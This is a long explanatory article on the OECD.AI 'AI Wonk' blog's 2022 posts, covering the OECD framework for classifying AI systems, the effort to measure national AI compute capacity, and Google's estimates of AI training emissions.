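# The OECD's AI Wonk blog in 2022: classifying AI systems, measuring compute and finding tools for trustworthy AI

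## The blog, its publisher and what it published in 2022

The AI Wonk is the blog of OECD.AI, a website on artificial intelligence policy run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It publishes posts by OECD staff, outside experts who advise the organisation, and guests from companies, governments and research groups. In 2022 many of the posts followed three OECD projects. One produced a scheme for classifying AI systems, another worked on measuring how much computing capacity countries have for AI and the environmental impact of that capacity, and a third gathered tools meant to make AI systems trustworthy.

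### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris, with 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It collects statistics, compares national policies and drafts standards for its members to adopt. It cannot pass laws, license products or fine companies. Governments that adopt an OECD Recommendation make a political commitment that no court enforces.

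In May 2019 the members adopted a Recommendation on AI, whose core is the OECD AI Principles. Five of them describe what a trustworthy AI system should be like:

- It serves inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It respects human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- It is transparent and explainable.
- It is robust, secure and safe.
- Someone is accountable for it.

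Five more are addressed to governments. *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (Perset, 2022) summarizes them as covering research and development; data, computing and other technologies; the regulatory environment; jobs and skills; and international cooperation and measurement.

The AI Principles are not binding, but *AI 'must put people first'* (Public Finance Focus, 2019) noted when they came out that earlier OECD principles in other fields had helped governments design national laws. The G20 adopted its own version of the AI Principles, drawn from the OECD's, in June 2019. By July 2021, 46 governments had adhered to the OECD's Principles, including eight from outside the organisation, according to an OECD event summary (2022). The Principles have entered law mainly through their vocabulary. According to the OECD's overview of the Principles, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States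 and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance. Governments updated the text in 2024, with more on safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information.

In a December 2022 talk at the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, Karine Perset of the OECD discussed how the organisation saw its role. Perset said that too much regulation and too little would both be a problem, and that the urgent job was to make national rules interoperable, so that a company or regulator in one country could work with those of another.

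### The website and its experts

OECD.AI went online in February 2020. Slides the OECD (2022) presented in March 2022 divide it into five parts: the expert network and the blog, the Principles, trends and data, policy areas, and a database of countries' AI initiatives.

The Working Party on AI Governance and the Network of Experts, also called ONE AI, are behind the site. The Working Party oversees the OECD's work on AI policy. The network advises the Working Party, as the OECD's page *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability* explains. Its members include officials who coordinate national AI strategies, computer scientists and engineers, and specialists in law and ethics. Every year, national and stakeholder delegations renew their representatives or nominate new ones, according to the OECD.

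In 2022 the experts worked in three groups, one for each project. One covered classification and risk, another covered tools and accountability, and the third was a task force on AI compute, the specialised hardware and software that train and run AI models. The OECD (2021) had already listed in an October 2021 outline a database of tools for trustworthy AI and a way to measure countries' compute. It called compute one of three key enablers of AI, along with data and algorithms.

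### Who speaks in a post

The OECD set up the blog so that experts could present current issues to a wider public. Each post carries a disclaimer that its opinions and arguments are the authors' alone and may not reflect the views of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) or their member countries. The GPAI is an alliance of governments that started in June 2020 with 15 members, and the OECD hosts its secretariat, according to the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*.

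Citing the blog therefore means naming the author rather than writing "the OECD recommends", even when the author is on the OECD's staff. Where a post summarises an OECD report, it is better to cite the report. Only the Recommendation carries the formal agreement of governments.

### The posts of 2022

The OECD's topic listings give a date and a one-line summary for each post. Together they include 26 posts from 2022, the first on 8 February and the last on 6 December, with none in June. Most of these appear in the longest listing, from the OECD's pages on risk and accountability. Because the listings are organised by topic rather than year, posts filed under other topics could be missing from the count.

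Eleven of the 26 directly concern the three projects. One of them, *What do AI systems and cows have in common?* (2022), is by the leaders of the classification project and reports on the conference session that launched their framework. It describes how Dewey Murdick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared AI systems to livestock. Data are the feed, and the owner should know what the animals eat, where it comes from and whether it suits them. Outputs are the milk and wool, and evaluation is the health check. The comparison is useful when an owner has many systems and needs to pick out the ones that have strayed from human oversight. These systems use automated data, act with little human involvement and make forecasts, a task the project's leaders call notoriously hard.

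The other fifteen posts range widely. In *AI in financial services* (2022), a member of the Network of Experts who works at the research firm Emerj writes that chatbots get the publicity in banking, but that "safely over half" of the funds raised by AI companies serving banks go to compliance, cybersecurity and fraud detection. This is Emerj's estimate, and the post doesn't give the figures behind it. The author sees two opportunities for the OECD in banking. Its fairness principle could guide decisions such as lending, where bias may break the law, and a ranking of applications by risk could reassure executives who now fear that any AI system will embarrass them.

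*Korea is leading an exemplary AI transition* (2022) is closer to a government brochure. It describes the "data dam", a store of public and purchased data for training AI, and a hub that offers companies this data and cloud computing. Small firms receive vouchers to buy AI services. The author links these policies to Korea's rise of nineteen places, to seventh, in a 2020 ranking of governments' readiness for AI. That is a large rise to credit to a strategy from December 2019 and a Digital New Deal launched in July 2020. The more interesting final part warns that regulation that lags behind the technology could burden small firms, and that differing national rules could split markets.

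An OECD listing includes a post of 4 May on the complex and fast-changing law that organisations face when they deploy AI. Molly Lesher, whom the OECD describes as a senior analyst and economist there, published *Leveraging AI, big data analytics and people to fight untruths online* (2022) two days later. The post distinguishes disinformation, misinformation, contextual deception, propaganda and satire by whether the spreader means harm and how far the creator has fabricated the content. These distinctions are useful because a rule aimed at people who invent falsehoods will not fit people who pass them on in good faith. Lesher reports that the British fact-checkers Full Fact, using AI tools built with Google, can process 1,000 times more content than before, but that automated systems tend to label a claim simply true or false and can make wrong accusations. Lesher therefore wants human judgement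 kept in the process.

*AI needs the right trade policies to flourish* (2022) describes how trade barriers hinder AI development. Tariffs raise the price of hardware, licensing rules and short work permits keep specialists out, and limits on moving data abroad leave developers with smaller and less varied datasets. An OECD index of barriers to digital services had risen by 11% since 2014. The three authors, named on the OECD's page on Javier Lopez Gonzalez, accept that countries have legitimate reasons to regulate data flows but object to how much the rules differ.

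DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used the blog to present its own product. *AlphaFold* (2022) describes a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and a free database that grew in a year from about 350,000 predicted structures to more than 200 million. DeepMind counted over 500,000 researchers in 190 countries as users. Two other posts came from within or close to the Global Partnership. *Creating real-world data trusts* (2022) covers arrangements for looking after data on other people's behalf. The other post, which appears in the OECD's listings, is about a repository that classifies AI systems designed to fight COVID-19.

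Several posts during the year were about work. The OECD's listings include one from 3 March on using AI to narrow gender gaps in working life and one from 6 December on new employment rules and case law. On 27 September, a contributor supported compulsory bias audits for recruiting algorithms and asked why the audits should leave out transparency, safety and privacy. Two of the remaining posts, both in the OECD's listing on digital ecosystems, covered Thailand's skills shortage and whether British industry's management systems could keep up with AI. Another examined what Google searches reveal about each region's interests.

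The table shows titles in italics and subjects in plain text. A dash in the author column means the listing has no byline.

| Date (2022) | Title or subject | Author and affiliation | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Governments' need for compute capacity | – | Compute |
| 14 February | *Creating real-world data trusts* | Jessica Montgomery, Neil Lawrence, Seongtak Oh (for a GPAI working group) | – |
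| 17 February | The classification framework | – | Classification |
| 2 March | *What do AI systems and cows have in common?* | Leaders of the classification project | Classification |
| 3 March | Gender gaps in working life | – | – |
| 9 March | *AI in financial services* | A Network of Experts member (Emerj) | – |
| 10 March | *Korea is leading an exemplary AI transition* | – | – |
| 6 April | A repository of AI systems against COVID-19 | – | – |
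| 7 April | A business project on the AI Principles | – | Tools |
| 12 April | Cutting the carbon footprint of machine learning | – | Compute |
| 19 April | Seven company case studies | Business at OECD | Tools |
| 19 April | Industry governance in the UK | – | – |
| 4 May | The legal landscape for deploying AI | – | – |
| 6 May | *Leveraging AI, big data analytics and people to fight untruths online* | Molly Lesher (OECD) | – |
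| 21 July | *AI needs the right trade policies to flourish* | Janos Ferencz, Javier Lopez Gonzalez, Irene Oliván Garcia (OECD) | – |
| 15 August | AI skills in Thailand | – | – |
| 16 August | A testing framework and toolkit for AI governance | – | Tools |
| 31 August | *AlphaFold* | DeepMind | – |
| 27 September | Audits of recruiting algorithms | – | – |
| 29 September | Search trends by country | – | – |
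| 18 October | Biased outcomes | – | Tools |
| 21 October | Responsible AI licences | – | Tools |
| 7 November | *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* | Group including Future of Life Institute staff | – |
| 9 November | Smart energy systems | – | Compute |
| 17 November | AI computing's effects on the planet | – | Compute |
| 6 December | Employment rules and case law | – | – |

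### General-purpose AI, and what came only in 2023

The 7 November post, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2022), came closest to discussing the large models that soon dominated AI policy. Its argument and some of its wording also appear in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a working paper by Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022). Several of them worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

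They worried about a gap in the EU's draft AI Act. The draft sorted systems into risk categories partly by their intended purpose, but a model that can take on unplanned tasks has no single intended purpose. They proposed defining a general-purpose system as one that can perform, or adapt to, a range of distinct tasks, including some for which nobody deliberately trained it. This definition would cover the language model GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, but not a face-matching program, however many places used it. They warned that without a clear definition, responsibility for safety might fall to no one, or to parties unable to bear it.

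This argument is about legal duties, not extinction or loss of control. None of the one-line summaries from 2022 mentions existential risk or frontier models, a term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the OECD's listing of posts on safety, existential risk first appears on 26 January 2023. Frontier AI first appears on 5 July 2023, in a post calling for "unprecedented safety measures", and again on 13 July, in a post on DeepMind's ideas for governing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, three weeks after the post on general-purpose systems.

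### An outside count of the policy database

The blog shares its website with the database of national AI initiatives. In 2022, Susan Aaronson of George Washington University examined what a reader could learn from that database. She wanted to know how governments try to build trust in AI and whether they check that their efforts work.

*Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* shows that the database held 814 entries covering 62 governments on 25 August 2022. Some initiatives appeared twice, so there were fewer separate policies. Only 48 entries, about 6%, were for initiatives marked as evaluated. Aaronson followed these up and found that four had a finished evaluation with a clear method.

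The policies in the other entries may still have worked. Many national AI strategies were only two or three years old, which is early for a serious evaluation, and a government may evaluate a programme without telling the OECD. But a minister looking for a policy to copy could find hundreds of examples on the site and almost no evidence about which had worked.

### The blog in 2026

The AI Wonk is still running. In October 2026, OECD's *The AI Wonk* page described it as a place for the Network of Experts and guests to share their experience and research, in a continuing conversation about the AI Principles. By late November, the OECD had rewritten the description. OECD's *The AI Wonk Blog* now describes evidence-based insights into AI developments and policy from "OECD experts" and guest contributors, and no longer mentions the Principles.

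The blog's subjects have also changed. Two posts in September 2026 covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and another covered how a reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI fits with the EU's AI Act. The newest post, from 19 November, is about AI governance in Southeast Asia. The Global Partnership, a separate body in 2022, has since combined with the OECD's own AI work under the GPAI name, according to the OECD's site. The blog still carries its disclaimer, so posts from 2026 represent only the views of the people who signed them.

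## The framework for classifying AI systems

An OECD blog post of 17 February 2022 introduced the classification framework five days before its release. It argues that the risk of an AI system depends on where people use it and whom it affects, as well as on the technology. Face recognition on a smartphone, for example, protects the owner, but it "can threaten human rights and liberties in other circumstances". The post doesn't specify the circumstances, but one would be the use of cameras to pick out individuals in a crowd of protesters. An earlier OECD post, on the first draft of the framework, says that banks decide on mortgages with essentially the same technology that recommends films, but a mistake about a mortgage does far more harm.

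If this is right, a law that regulates a technique will restrict harmless uses and miss harmful ones. Policymakers need a way to describe both a system and the setting where it is used, and the framework is the OECD's attempt to provide one.

### Five dimensions, 37 criteria

The OECD (2022) published its report on the framework on 22 February. The report sorts 37 criteria into five dimensions. It links each dimension to stages in a system's life and to the people involved at those stages, so that a regulator who finds a problem knows whom to ask.

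| Dimension | Criteria | Lifecycle stage | Who is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and Planet | 6 | Use | End-users and everyone the system affects |
| Economic Context | 6 | Planning and design; operation and monitoring | System operators |
| Data and Input | 9 | Collecting and processing data | Data collectors and processors |
| AI Model | 11 | Building, verifying and validating | Developers and modellers |
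| Task and Output | 5 | Deployment | System integrators |

People and Planet covers how much training the users have, who else the system affects, whether those people can opt out or contest a result, and what the system could do to their rights, well-being and jobs. The framework separates users from affected people because they are often not the same. For example, a bank employee may use a credit score to decide whether an applicant gets a loan.

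The Economic Context dimension covers the industry, the business function, the scale of deployment and the maturity of the technology. It also covers whether the system serves a critical function, one whose interruption would seriously harm health, safety, essential services or prosperity. A critical sector can contain non-critical systems, such as software that tracks working hours in a hospital. The OECD left military uses out of the framework.

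The criteria for Data and Input include how people or sensors collected the data, who holds rights over them and whether they identify individuals. Another criterion is provenance, which ranges roughly from data that people knowingly provide, such as a licence application, to data that others observe, such as browsing habits, to data derived from other data.

AI Model is the most technical dimension. It distinguishes models built on human-written rules from those that find patterns in data, and models that stay fixed from those that keep changing in use. Another criterion is whether customers use a ready-made model or retrain it. A developer that offers many customers the same model is usually best placed to manage most of the risk, but much of the responsibility shifts to a customer who retrains it.

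Task and Output describes what the system does, using seven categories such as recognition, forecasting and personalisation, and how freely it acts. The scale for autonomy has four levels:

- **None:** the system only advises, and a human may ignore it.
- **Low:** the system acts if a human agrees.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a human vetoes.
- **High:** the system acts without human involvement.

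The framework describes an AI system without giving it a total score or risk level. It also leaves out what a company does to govern its systems and reduce their risks. Two banks could therefore get identical entries for their software even if only one had tested it for bias.

### A credit-scoring system, step by step

The report works through four examples, including a system that helps a bank decide whom to lend to. Its users are bank employees, whom the OECD classes as amateurs, meaning people without training in the system. The system affects consumers, who cannot opt out. Possible effects include unequal treatment and harm to economic and social rights.

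The system belongs to the finance sector, runs for profit, is broadly deployed and uses mature technology. The OECD considers it critical. Its data come from expert rules, applicants' own statements, payment histories and other scores, and they identify individuals. Some of the data, such as gender, are static. The quality of the data is unknown.

The model is proprietary, combines rules with statistics, and adapts to new data during operation. Whether anyone can explain its results depends on the context. Its tasks are forecasting and reasoning, and it has low autonomy.

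People who cannot avoid the system are being judged on personal data of unknown quality, by a model that its owner keeps private and that changes over time. Knowing this, a policymaker can ask whether gender affects the score, whether applicants can get an explanation, who hears appeals, and whether anyone has checked the model since it last changed. Most of these questions would matter much less for a film recommender.

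But some of the entries are questionable. The report gives the credit-scoring system low autonomy, while the launch slides, OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), give the same kind of system medium autonomy. At low autonomy an employee has to approve a loan refusal, whereas at medium autonomy the refusal stands unless an employee objects. The report also lists credit scoring under "human language technologies", an odd category for a system that works on structured financial records. The entry for whether the system consists of one model or several is "Yes", which doesn't answer the question.

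### How the OECD made it

More than 60 experts worked on the framework from February 2020, mostly in online meetings. The first draft had four dimensions: context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. A public consultation in May and June 2021 brought in over 850 comments and survey responses, according to the launch slides.

The OECD report counts over 850 surveys, of which about 700 were incomplete. Respondents fully classified one of seven example systems in 151 surveys, and another 18 people classified a system of their own choice. Few people classified each example system, with 51 complete answers for a shopping recommendation engine and only seven for an iceberg detector.

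Respondents agreed more about people and economic context than about technical matters. On average, 85% gave the same answer on whether personal data were identifiable, compared with 56% on the level of autonomy and on how the model was built, and 52% on the quality of the data. Respondents also agreed more about specific systems than about general ones such as voice assistants.

The OECD rephrased several questions. It also put 13 of the 37 criteria in curly brackets to show that users should answer them only where objective and consistent information exists. The OECD attributes the brackets to inconsistent answers, but they only loosely match the survey results. Autonomy has no brackets despite only 56% agreement. The distinction between models that generate new material and models that sort existing material has brackets even though agreement was 80%, probably because 31% of respondents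 were unsure or left the answer blank.

### The CSET experiment

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had already tested an earlier version of the framework. The blog presented the results in December 2021, in the OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*. CSET was not independent of the framework, since its Dewey Murdick co-chaired the OECD's expert group and Catherine Aiken, who ran the experiment, helped draft the report on it.

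*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) compared four frameworks. Frameworks A, B and C, which CSET developed in discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security, had only two criteria, autonomy and impact. They differed mainly in how they labelled and explained the levels of autonomy. Framework D was the OECD's draft, cut down to the nine criteria that were most developed at the time.

Aiken recruited members of the US public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In September 2020, 182 people used framework A, half of them with a summary table to consult. In December, another 179 used B, C or D. Together they made 1,831 classifications of systems that included a missile defence system, a drug-interaction predictor and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Aiken called an answer consistent if at least 65% of users gave it, and accurate if at least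 65% of users matched the experts' answer.

With the OECD draft, 51% of the answers were consistent and 48% were accurate. Framework C scored 44% on both measures. The OECD's lead came from its additional criteria, because on autonomy and impact alone it scored 43% for consistency, almost the same as C. On the five AI systems that all four groups classified, C did best, with 60%. Framework A without the summary table was the weakest, with a rate of consistent and accurate answers less than half that of the best frameworks. Its individual users got 43% of their answers right on average, compared with 60% for users of C.

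People using the OECD draft did well on a system's sector, its impact and its tasks. They did badly on the following:

- **Autonomy:** no system out of seven got an accurate, consistent answer.
- **How the model learned:** only AlphaGo Zero did.
- **Structure of the data:** two systems did, and for three others the answers were no better than random.

Even when most users agreed, they were not always accurate. For the drug-interaction predictor, 76% of users chose medium autonomy, while the experts had chosen low. 64% thought that a tool for scoring the quality of face photographs posed a fundamental risk to human rights. Aiken suggests that public debate about face recognition may have influenced them.

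CSET's expert panel judged that credit scoring was not a critical activity, but the OECD's report later said that it was. Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker measure because the experts sometimes disagreed and lacked complete knowledge of the systems.

Many people also gave up. *OECD Classification Framework* (2021), a memo on the early results dated 11 January, gives figures from when 38 people had finished with the OECD draft. People who quit after reading that draft made up 48% of all partial responses, compared with 10% for those who had read the other frameworks. Of those who read the instructions but classified nothing, 76% had been given the OECD draft. These percentages are shares of the people who quit, not of all readers, but they suggest that the 51% comes from an unusually patient group.

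The final framework differs a good deal from the draft that CSET tested. It has 37 criteria, compared with nine in the test, and a fifth dimension, People and Planet, which the OECD separated from context. Some of the changes match the memo's advice. The memo recommended asking whether a decision can be reversed, and the final version includes this under opting out and redress. The memo also criticized the lack of answer categories for technical maturity, and the final version has nine. But the OECD kept most of the technical details about data and models, although the memo had questioned whether they were worth the extra work for users. CSET's results therefore come from a shorter and simpler questionnaire, and probably overstate how well the published one works.

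### What followed from the promises

According to the February post, the framework would help with sector-specific schemes, registries of AI systems, risk assessment and incident reporting. Its first test was in health care, where the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the health service, was looking for a way to judge medical AI. Researchers compared 21 candidate schemes against nine standard topics of health technology assessment and ranked the OECD's as the most complete, according to the launch slides. An international panel also rated it highest.

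In an earlier review for NICE, *Classification of AI technologies*, Chalkidou, Erskine and colleagues concluded from searches in late 2020 that a coarse classification was the most practical. The experts they consulted warned against "artificial partitions" between techniques and preferred to sort systems by clinical risk and autonomy. Their preference supports using autonomy as a criterion, although CSET's volunteers could not apply it reliably.

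According to NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, NICE added AI to its standards in August 2022 after a literature review, interviews and a structured process for reaching expert consensus. The standards are voluntary, but health service buyers can use them, and researchers have taken them up. *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software*, a study protocol, describes a plan to turn them into requirements for software that screens diabetic patients' eyes. By then the general scheme had become specialised. The launch slides include clinical liability, local performance and staff training, which no all-purpose questionnaire would cover in detail.

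The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had two staff members in the OECD's expert group, adopted the five dimensions in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. It modified them slightly, broadening the economic context and stressing testing throughout a system's life. NIST uses the dimensions to show who is involved at each stage, a looser use than classifying individual systems by the OECD's criteria.

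The OECD needed more than the classification for its own risk assessment. A month after the launch, *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022) outlined five steps to repeat at each stage of the lifecycle: define the relevant principles and people, assess the risks, mitigate them, monitor the results, and assure others through audits or certificates. The classification helps mainly with the first two steps and does not measure whether a safeguard works.

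In February 2025, three years after the classification framework came out, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria. It keeps the five dimensions as headings and adds others for the incident and the harm it caused. By late 2021, CSET's annotators had already used news reports of incidents to classify more than 100 systems along the lines of the OECD draft. Aiken notes that such a sample includes only systems whose failures reached the press.

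Registries are the hardest of the promised uses. People in a policy discussion can talk through a disagreement about a category, but two agencies that run the same software need to enter the same answers in a registry without consulting each other. The surveys of 2021 suggest that they often would not do so for autonomy or model type. A registry limited to sector, purpose, affected people and personal data would be less informative but easier to trust.

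### General-purpose models, agents and the new definition

The OECD says the framework works best for a known system in a known setting. Its report also covers the language model GPT-3, which people can apply in almost any sector, so the OECD classified it for one use, creative writing. In that role GPT-3 has amateur users who can opt out, a narrow deployment, no critical function and low autonomy. The OECD warns that an application giving medical advice would need different treatment.

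This is consistent with the framework's main argument, but it means the entry describes a writing tool, not GPT-3. Someone who wanted to regulate the model itself would learn little from it. The entry for how the developer provides and maintains the model is "context-dependent", and this is the criterion that helps to assign responsibility. Another entry describes GPT-3 as evolving during operation, although its parameters stayed fixed while people used it. The report suggests combining three of the criteria in curly brackets to indicate how general a system is: the scale of the data, the way the developer provides the model, and the combination of several tasks.

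Generated content also fit awkwardly into the scheme. It appeared under combined tasks, again as an example in brackets, rather than as one of the seven tasks. The CSET memo had proposed a simple tick box for systems that generate content, because that distinction mattered so much for policy.

The OECD's definition of an AI system had a similar gap. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions "for a given set of objectives". OECD governments revised it in November 2023, adding "content" to the list of outputs and allowing for implicit as well as explicit objectives, which suits models whose goals come partly from training data. Under the new definition, systems infer from their input how to produce outputs, and they differ in how far they adapt after deployment. The definition also keeps the word "decisions", which the classification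 experts had removed from their own version, arguing that only humans make actual decisions.

AI agents make the framework's autonomy scale more important. The same model has no autonomy when it drafts an email for someone to send, and high autonomy when it sends the email itself. A user can switch between the two by changing a permission, so a classification made at launch may soon be wrong. The 2022 report anticipated part of this problem. It describes systems that combine several tasks as networks of agents, and warns that one developer can plan and test a single hybrid system, but nobody can do this for a network of such systems. The framework can still describe each agent in the network, but it has no criterion for how the agents affect one another.

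## Measuring computing capacity and its environmental cost

The OECD's second project tried to measure the computing capacity that AI systems run on. As the blog reported on 8 February 2022, many governments did not know how much AI compute they needed. Demand was growing fast. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) cites an OpenAI estimate that the computation in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Many countries had written AI strategies without checking whether they had the computing capacity to carry them out.

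### A task force chaired by a chip seller

The OECD set up its compute task force in late 2020, according to its page on the group. The chair was Keith Strier, a vice-president of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs of national governments* reported that Strier had previously worked with dozens of governments at the consulting firm Ernst and Young. In a concept note, *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, Strier set out three questions for a government to answer: how much AI compute the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough for the country's plans.

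Nvidia stands to gain when a government answers no to the last question. Other suppliers also took part, and the Blueprint thanks contributors from Intel, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon's cloud business. The work would have been hard to do without them, because they hold most of the data. Strier later shared the chair with British officials, the head of a Japanese public supercomputing centre and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic. OECD staff led the drafting.

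The Blueprint recommends no particular purchase, sets no spending target and notes that a good laptop can be enough for students and junior researchers. But some of the questions it lists for governments reflect the supplier's point of view, such as "Is cost a barrier to investment?" A finance ministry would also want to know what else the money could buy, and whether the country needs its own machines at all.

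### Why national compute is hard to count

AI compute has no natural unit. The expert group describes it as "stacks", or layers, of processors, memory, storage, networks and software, whose performance depends on how well they work together. Adding up the theoretical speeds of a country's chips would therefore give a misleading total.

In the Top500 list of supercomputers, the best-known international comparison, a country's rank depends on whether one counts machines or adds up their performance. In November 2022 China had 32% of the machines on the list and the United States had 25%. By total performance, the United States had 44%, Japan 13% and China 11%. Neither ranking measures AI capacity. The list relies on voluntary submissions, tests machines on a set of linear equations and doesn't separate AI from other scientific work. Ten small machines also cannot replace one large machine with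 the same total speed, because a single task cannot run across all ten.

Computing capacity is also hard to assign to a country. A data centre in Ireland might belong to an American company and serve a hospital in Spain, so it could count as Irish, American or partly Spanish, depending on whether the measure is location, ownership or use. Strier left open whether foreign-owned or foreign-based machines could count as domestic. The concept note also left out phones, cameras and other devices outside data centres, although it cited a prediction that 80% of AI compute would move to them within a few years.

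Cloud companies often treat the size and use of their facilities as trade secrets, and many users don't keep records. In 2022, the expert group surveyed people who knew about AI compute and received 118 complete responses. Only 27% said their organisation measured its capacity, while 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% did not measure it and 20% did not know. Just over half had trouble getting enough compute. Cost was the main barrier for 44% of respondents and availability for 13%. The sample was small and self-selected, but if specialists lack these figures, a national statistical office will struggle to collect them.

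### The Blueprint's plan

The OECD published the Blueprint in February 2023. It organises a national compute plan under three headings:

- **Capacity:** how much compute exists, who needs it, and how supply and demand will change.
- **Effectiveness:** whether the country has the skills, laws, research and affordable access to use its machines well.
- **Resilience:** whether supply is secure, who owns and controls it, and what it costs the environment.

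The second heading matters because a government can buy a supercomputer that few of its researchers know how to use. According to the Blueprint, a country can "scale up" by building a few large systems to train the most complex models, or "scale out" by spreading many smaller systems among universities and firms. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out by installing small clusters in several universities, an approach that a ranking by total compute alone would undervalue.

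Under each heading, the OECD mostly gives governments questions to ask. It offers no formula for how much compute is enough. Its list of possible indicators is preliminary, and the OECD acknowledges that much of the data for them may not be public. The Blueprint is therefore a plan for measurement that had not yet begun.

### Mapping the cloud

The most concrete result so far came in October 2025 with *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues. Three of them, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, had already mapped cloud facilities in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. The OECD paper covers only the public cloud, meaning computing that any customer can rent. It excludes companies' private clusters and government supercomputers, for which public data are scarcer.

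The method uses information that cloud companies show their customers. Researchers list each provider's "cloud regions", the areas where it runs data centres, and record which AI chips customers can rent there. They then count the regions in each country. The full method covers nine providers that account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, a blog post about the paper.

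A smaller pilot in 2023 covered six providers and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, with 101 of the regions in OECD countries. Of the 38 OECD members, 13 had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models. Another four had chips that could run such models but not train them. The other 21 had no public cloud AI compute from these providers.

Those 21 countries may have better access to computing power than they appear to. Their companies can rent chips in other countries, and a country with a large public supercomputer would still fall into this group. Location does matter in some cases, such as when an application needs a very fast response or a government wants legal power over the machines.

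The OECD has since automated the collection. According to its notes on the data, it queries seven providers, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and three Chinese companies, by "availability zone", a smaller unit within a region. It sorts chips into four tiers, from those that can train models to those unsuitable for AI, and gives each zone the tier of its best chip, so a zone with a handful of top chips is in the same tier as one with 100,000.

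The tiers also become outdated quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and the V100 is now in the second tier, which the OECD considers unfit for training. Nvidia makes nine of the 19 chip models in the top tier.

These data partly answer Strier's question about how countries compare. Because the providers don't reveal the number of chips, the data cannot show how much compute a country has or whether it has enough. The OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity, which would give a better idea of scale. It also planned to use the cloud data in its OECD.AI Index, a composite measure of national AI capabilities that the OECD (2026) published in February 2026.

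### How Google cut the carbon from one training run

In *Reducing the carbon emissions of AI*, posted on the blog on 12 April 2022, researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, argued that developers could dramatically cut the emissions from AI's energy use by making good choices about four things, which they called the 4Ms: Model, Machine, Mechanization and Map. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gives the full calculation.

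The calculation starts with the energy used by a training run, which is the number of hours, times the number of processors, times the average power of each, times the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.6 means that cooling and power losses add 60% to the energy the computers use. Multiplying the run's total energy by the emissions per unit of electricity gives its carbon emissions.

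Each M reduces one or more of these terms. The comparison starts with the Transformer, a 2017 language model trained on Nvidia's P100 chip in an average data centre with an average electricity mix. It ends with Primer, a 2021 model of the same quality trained on Google's TPU v4 chip in an efficient Google data centre with mostly carbon-free electricity.

| Choice | Change from 2017 to 2021 | Reduction | Cumulative reduction |
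|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Transformer to Primer | 4.2 times | 4.2 times less energy |
| Machine | P100 to TPU v4 | 13.7 times | 57 times less energy |
| Mechanization | Average data centre to Google's | 1.4 times | 83 times less energy |
| Map | Average electricity to a cleaner location | 9 times | 747 times less carbon |

Multiplying the blog post's rounded factors, 4 × 14 × 1.4, gives about 78 times less energy, and multiplying by the further factor of 9 gives about 700 times less carbon. The unrounded results are 83 and 747.

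The reduction looks larger because the starting point is the P100, which Nvidia designed for graphics rather than AI. It is now in the lowest tier of the OECD's cloud data, classed as unsuitable for AI work. Someone who already used AI chips in a modern data centre would save much less.

Some of the savings are also hard to repeat. Cloud data centres already had a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.1, so eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about another 9% of their energy. Locations with low-carbon electricity have limited data-centre capacity, and some developers cannot move their data to places such as Oklahoma.

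A second example compares GPT-3 with GLaM, a Google model from 2021 that performed better. GLaM has seven times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 8% of them for any piece of text. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines the greenhouse gases. Training GLaM took 456 megawatt-hours and emitted 40 tonnes. The blog attributes this 14-fold reduction in emissions to the 4Ms. Energy use fell by a factor of only 2.8, and the rest of the reduction came from electricity that emitted about a fifth as much per megawatt-hour.

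### Correcting the critics

Patterson and colleagues were also responding to alarming estimates. In 2019, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that Google's automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes. Google's actual figure was 3.2 tonnes. The Amherst researchers had assumed older chips and an average data centre, and had not realised that the search used small test versions of the task.

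Other papers then mistook the search, which happens once, for the training of a single model. That training run emitted less than 2.4 kilograms, so their figure was about 120,000 times too high. Patterson and colleagues call the original mistake understandable because outsiders had no access to Google's internal data. They recommend that developers publish their energy use and emissions.

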